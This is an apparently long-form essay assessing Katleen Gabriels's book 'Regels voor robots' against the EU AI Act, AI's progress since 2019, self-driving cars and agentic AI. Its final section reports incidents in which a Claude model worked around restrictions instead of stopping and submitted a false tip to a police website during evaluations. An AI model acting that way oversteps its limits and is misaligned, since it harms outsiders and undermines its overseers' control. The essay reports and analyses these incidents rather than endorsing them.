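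Since February 2025 the Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions. The Commission also lists emotion recognition among the high-risk uses, which are legal if they meet certain requirements. Gabriels's complaint was that much of this software doesn't work. A ban limited to certain settings only partly addresses that, because the software is no more reliable elsewhere, such as in a shop.

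The Act bans nine practices, and distraction by design is not one of them. Two of the bans cover harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, but an ordinary autoplay function would probably not count as either.

On bias, the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have ways to detect, prevent and correct biases that could endanger people, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. This duty does not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July amendment, postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. For high-risk systems that public authorities already use by then, the deadline is 2 August 2030. A tax office with a risk algorithm like the Dutch one could therefore have until almost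 eleven years after *Regels voor robots* came out to comply, although privacy and discrimination law apply in the meantime.

The amendment did remove one obstacle to finding bias. Checking whether an algorithm treats people of foreign descent worse requires knowing who they are, and privacy law restricts the use of that data. Companies and agencies may now process data on ethnic origin, health and other sensitive matters if this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must show that other data would not do, and delete the sensitive data afterwards. However, only providers of high-risk systems have a duty to look for bias. The new article, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu as *Article 4a*, expressly creates no such obligation. The makers of many products can therefore still skip the check, as the makers of the soap dispenser did.

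Transparency rules came sooner. Since 2 December 2026 they have also covered older systems that generate images, sound, video or text. But these rules concern AI-generated content, whereas Gabriels was asking how a system reaches its decisions.

The postponement came about because the European standards bodies missed their April and August 2025 deadlines for writing technical standards, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. They published one, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The amendment also weakened a duty related to Gabriels's wish for better education. Organisations that provide or use AI no longer have to ensure that their staff understand it well enough, but they must still take measures to help staff learn about it.

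Critics disagree about what is wrong with the law. *The European Union's AI Act* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, argues that the law leaves critical regulatory tasks to AI providers without adequate oversight. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the law demands too much for high-risk systems and that the amendment mainly bought time. Both could be right, since a company can have a lot of paperwork and very little outside inspection. The chapter's criticism is more damaging for Gabriels's purposes, because it suggests that ethics by design will still depend largely on companies' goodwill.

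### A right to refuse

Gabriels's later work gives more attention to people who would rather not use a technology at all. In October 2023 Belgian newspapers reported that the grid operator Fluvius was taking someone to court for refusing a smart electricity meter, the first time it had done so. Gabriels admitted that she didn't know the facts of the case, but used it to ask whether there should be a right to refuse. Her essay appeared in Nowotny, Van Hoyweghen and Vandewalle's *AI als aanjager van verandering* (2023), a report by the Flemish academy of sciences.

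For Gabriels, refusal includes much more than not using a technology. Some people hide or scramble their data, or attach an activity tracker to a pet. Artists can use a program called Nightshade to add noise to their pictures so that companies can't easily train AI on them. In 2011 Max Schrems used the law to request everything Facebook had stored about him, received more than 1,200 pages, and went on to become a privacy activist. Gabriels notes that the right to strike and the right to refuse unsafe work are already rights of refusal. She suggests a similar right to refuse some kinds of AI in public infrastructure, but leaves open what form it should take.

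Refusing AI can cost money. Gabriels, Verstrynge and Campagne (2024), in *(Ref)using AI*, discuss clothes by the Italian company Cap_able, whose patterns make facial recognition cameras detect an animal instead of the wearer, and point out that not everyone can afford them. Collective refusal seems more promising. A group of Dutch schools jointly negotiated better privacy conditions with Google and Zoom, which a single school could hardly have done.

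A right to refuse is also of little use without an alternative. A parent who objected to the tax office's algorithm would have needed an official to assess the application instead, and assurance that objecting would not look suspicious. The right would therefore have to come with a duty on the agency, and Gabriels's essay does not work out what that duty would be. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* notes that the AI Act gives patients no specific right to refuse automated decisions. Such a right would be compatible with Gabriels's remark that diagnosing breast cancer without AI may one day be immoral, because a hospital's duty to offer the software doesn't oblige a patient to accept it.

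Gabriels is now studying the moral basis of the AI Act itself, according to Maastricht University's *Katleen Gabriels (K.)*, as part of REMIT, a European research project running from 2023 to 2027. Albayrakoğlu and Aydin (2026) studied a similar question by using language models to measure how close the Act's text is in meaning to different moral theories. They found that deontology, which judges actions by duties and rules, had the most influence overall. This result is less informative than it sounds, because almost any law consists of duties and rules. The Act also sorts AI systems by the harm they might do, which is reasoning about consequences.

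## How was the book received, and how have its claims about AI aged?

The panel at the book's launch included some of the politicians and engineers Gabriels wanted to reach. Maastricht University lists Bram Vanderborght, Alexander De Croo, the AI specialist Mieke De Ketelaere and the moral philosopher Freddy Mortier as panellists. De Croo became Belgium's prime minister the following October. Tim Verheyden, a journalist at the Flemish public broadcaster VRT, moderated. Guests at a book launch usually favour the book, so the panel is better evidence of Gabriels's contacts than of the quality of her argument.

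### Press and public talks

The next day she discussed the book on *De Afspraak*, a Belgian national television talk show. In mid-December she gave an interview to Innovation Origins and appeared on a regional radio programme in Limburg, according to Maastricht University's *Press/Media*, a dated list of her appearances. One headline from the week of the launch translates as "You can't give machines an ethical code". This fits her view that no checklist can settle every case, though it is an odd message given the book's title, which means *Rules for robots*.

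Only some of this attention was due to the book. *De Afspraak* had invited Gabriels in April 2019, seven months before publication, to talk about Mark Zuckerberg's call for more internet regulation. Other entries from the weeks after the launch concern her research in general or a news story, such as one about a playful robot dog that charmed the police. Journalists already knew her as someone who could explain technology, and the book gave them another reason to contact her.

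Her outreach beyond the university also helped. In 2020 she joined a round table on Europe's competitiveness at an AI summit organised by the news company POLITICO. She told Maastricht University that journalists and politicians don't attend academic conferences, and that she spent most of her free time on outreach. She kept using the book for these talks for some years. Maastricht University records one called *Regels voor robots* at the public library in Oss, a Dutch town, on 27 November 2022.

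### Prizes

The Dutch edition was considered for two philosophy prizes but won neither. One was the Hypatia Prize, which the Dutch branch of the Society for Women in Philosophy (SWIP-NL) awards every two years to the best, most stimulating and most topical philosophy book by a woman from the Netherlands or Flanders. The 2020 longlist had fifteen titles, according to SWIP-NL's *Online-uitreiking Hypatiaprijs 2020* (2020), and the jury shortlisted five, by Gabriels, Joke Hermsen, Monica Meijsing, Renée van Riessen and Ingrid Robeyns.

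Meijsing won with *Waar was ik toen ik er niet was?* ("Where was I when I wasn't there?"), a book about what makes someone a person. In the extract from its report in SWIP-NL's *Hypatialezing 2021*, the jury praises her for gradually developing a clear position of her own through case studies. The extract covers only the winner, so the jury's reasons for shortlisting Gabriels are unknown.

*Regels voor robots* also made the longlist for the Socratesbeker, or Socrates Cup, an annual prize for the most urgent, original and stimulating philosophy book in Dutch. This was a smaller distinction, since the jury longlisted twenty books from 2020, according to VUB's *Emiliano Acosta's Plato lezen longlisted for Socratesbeker*. Gabriels's first book, *Onlife*, had won the Book of the Year award for 2016 from the Flemish think tank Liberales.

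Gabriels won the Edmond Hustinx Prize, worth 15,000 euros, in 2021, but for her research rather than the book. Observant reported that the jury mentioned the research's "important social impact", to which her popular books may have contributed. The prize goes to a different faculty at Maastricht each year, and her own faculty had nominated her, so it is weak evidence of what outsiders thought of the book.

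### A review and a textbook

The scholarly reception is harder to trace. *Bespreking van Gabriels K* (Franssen, 2020) is a review of the Dutch edition by a philosopher of technology at Delft. Delft's repository holds only a catalogue record, without the text, so I can't tell whether the review was favourable. The initials T.M. suggest that the reviewer is Trijsje Franssen, who co-moderated a SWIP-NL event the next year, rather than Delft's better-known Maarten Franssen.

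The record gives volume 30, issue 2, but no journal. *Filosofie-Tijdschrift*, a Dutch-language philosophy journal, is a good candidate because its volume 30 also appeared in 2020. *Autonome Systemen en Morele Machines* ("Autonomous Systems and Moral Machines", 2020) appeared in issue 6 of that volume. But other journals may also have reached volume 30 that year.

It is also unclear whether lecturers used the English edition as an introductory textbook, as its publisher recommended. Gabriels could easily have assigned it herself, since she directed a bachelor's programme on this subject from 2020 to 2024. Reading lists from other universities would be better evidence, because lecturers there had no personal reason to choose it.

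### Language and autonomy

OpenAI released ChatGPT three days after Gabriels's talk in Oss. Around the time of publication, she had told Maastricht University that AI displayed hardly any autonomy and struggled with language. Both statements were reasonable then. The best language models of 2019 could write a fluent paragraph but soon contradicted themselves or drifted off the subject.

When Facebook banned pages that spread the QAnon conspiracy theory, it accidentally removed a Belgian satirical magazine as well. Gabriels said in late 2020 that this showed how much algorithms struggled with context, and she thought a technological fix unlikely. She was right about the software of the time but probably wrong about the fix. Telling satire from propaganda depends largely on interpreting text, and current language models can do that well enough to explain most jokes. By 2023 Gabriels herself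 was citing a model whose output experts mistook for a philosopher's.

Facebook might still remove the wrong magazine, though, because checking every post with a good model costs money. Gabriels said in the same interview that Facebook had a financial incentive to fight fake news, but also to do it as cheaply as possible. Her argument about incentives has aged better than her technical one because it didn't depend on what the software could do.

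Her remark about autonomy has aged just as badly, at least if autonomy means carrying out a long task without supervision. In 2019, programs such as AlphaGo chose their own moves, but only within the rules of one game. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, now measures the length of task a model can complete alone half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. It calls this the model's "time horizon". In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months.

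Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days. Nobody can write out every step of such a task in advance, so the model has to plan, find its mistakes and try something else. But it fails half the time on tasks of that length. METR's tasks also mostly involve software, so an agent that can fix a large program alone may still be very bad at other work, such as organising a school trip.

Philosophers often take autonomy to include choosing one's own goals. The models METR tested work towards goals that people give them, so one could still say that AI has little autonomy in this sense. Gabriels didn't define the word in the interview, but she contrasted it with skill at chess, which suggests that she meant the practical sense.

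### Consciousness and free will

The Dutch description on Bibliotheek.nl instead claims that robots that are self-aware and act out of free will are a long way off and may never exist. FASoS Weekly shortened this to the claim that robots "will not start acting independently anytime soon". This loses an important distinction, because a machine can act without supervision and still not be aware of anything. Driverless taxis already operate without supervision, so the shortened claim is out of date, though the original may well still be true.

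Nobody has shown that any current AI system is conscious, and researchers have no agreed test for consciousness. A chatbot's report that it has feelings is weak evidence, because it learned to write from text by people who have them.

Gabriels gave her own reasons in a column for Innovation Origins a week after the launch. She discussed the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thinks that people are "just" machines with emotions and that engineers will eventually build a computer with real emotions and consciousness. Brooks doesn't say when, which Gabriels called wise because the brain is extraordinarily complex and scientists know too little about how it works and evolved to replicate it.

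Her argument assumes that a conscious machine would have to copy the brain. Engineers built today's language models without first finding out how the brain produces language, so ignorance about the brain is a poor guide to what AI will be able to do. Consciousness may be different, but showing that would take a separate argument.

According to the SWIP-NL jury's summary of Meijsing's prize-winning book, self-awareness develops gradually in organisms, which distinguish themselves from their surroundings and keep a reduced sense of self even when asleep. If only organisms can be self-aware, better software brings robots no closer to it, and "perhaps never" is too cautious. If Brooks is right, nothing in principle prevents robots from becoming self-aware. AI's progress since 2019 doesn't settle this disagreement, because both sides can accept that machines now do far more than they did then.

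### Self-driving cars

Gabriels told Innovation Origins that self-driving cars would reduce accidents caused by human error and drunk drivers. In December 2019 this was a forecast, since hardly any cars carried the public without somebody at the wheel. It also left out the mistakes that software makes. Roads become safer only if those mistakes do less harm than the human errors they replace.

The evidence so far favours her. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of its driverless trips with human driving in the same areas. The driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. A company's study of its own product deserves some suspicion, but modest errors in the comparison could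 not explain differences this large.

The study covers one company in four American cities, up to January 2025. It also can't show much about deaths alone, because American drivers cause a little over one death per hundred million miles and would have caused few over the distance studied.

A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 is good support for Gabriels's complaint that trolley problems narrow the debate. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car made by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then misread the collision, and the car pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her about six metres. The software's mistake was to carry out a routine manoeuvre in the wrong situation, not to choose the wrong victim. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it said the company had misrepresented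 the safety of its technology.

### Designers of AI that acts on its own

Gabriels's focus on designers made sense for a soap dispenser, which does only what its makers built it to do. But an AI agent works out its own steps, some of which may surprise its makers, so it is less clear that designers are still the right people to hold responsible.

A small incident from July 2026 is a good test of the book's claims. One of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). It was one of several cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations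 and internal use* (October 2026) explains that in most of them the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company considered the impact minimal.

This weakens one part of Gabriels's case. When she spoke to Innovation Origins, she treated the dispenser's narrow design as a choice, but nobody at Anthropic chose to mislead the police. A quick test could not have ruled this out either, because an agent on the internet can do too many things for anyone to try them all. So it is harder to blame an individual engineer for a particular action.

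In her 2020 column on moral machines for Innovation Origins, Gabriels treated the idea of blaming the machine itself as fiction. Her example was *Real Humans*, a Swedish television series in which humanlike robots demand rights and can be held morally and legally responsible. For practical purposes she is still right. Claude has no money to compensate anyone, and the police had no use for an apology from it because they needed a company that would find the cause and prevent a repeat.

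Anthropic could do that because it had made the relevant decisions, including whether its models could reach real websites and how closely anyone watched them. After the incidents it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police had made none of these decisions and had even less control than the users Gabriels worries about, who can at least stop using a product. I think this strengthens her case for holding companies responsible.

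The incidents also complicate her call for testing before release, because Claude took some of its unintended actions during evaluations. When a system can act on its own, a test with access to the real world can itself harm outsiders, so the company needs safeguards for the test too.
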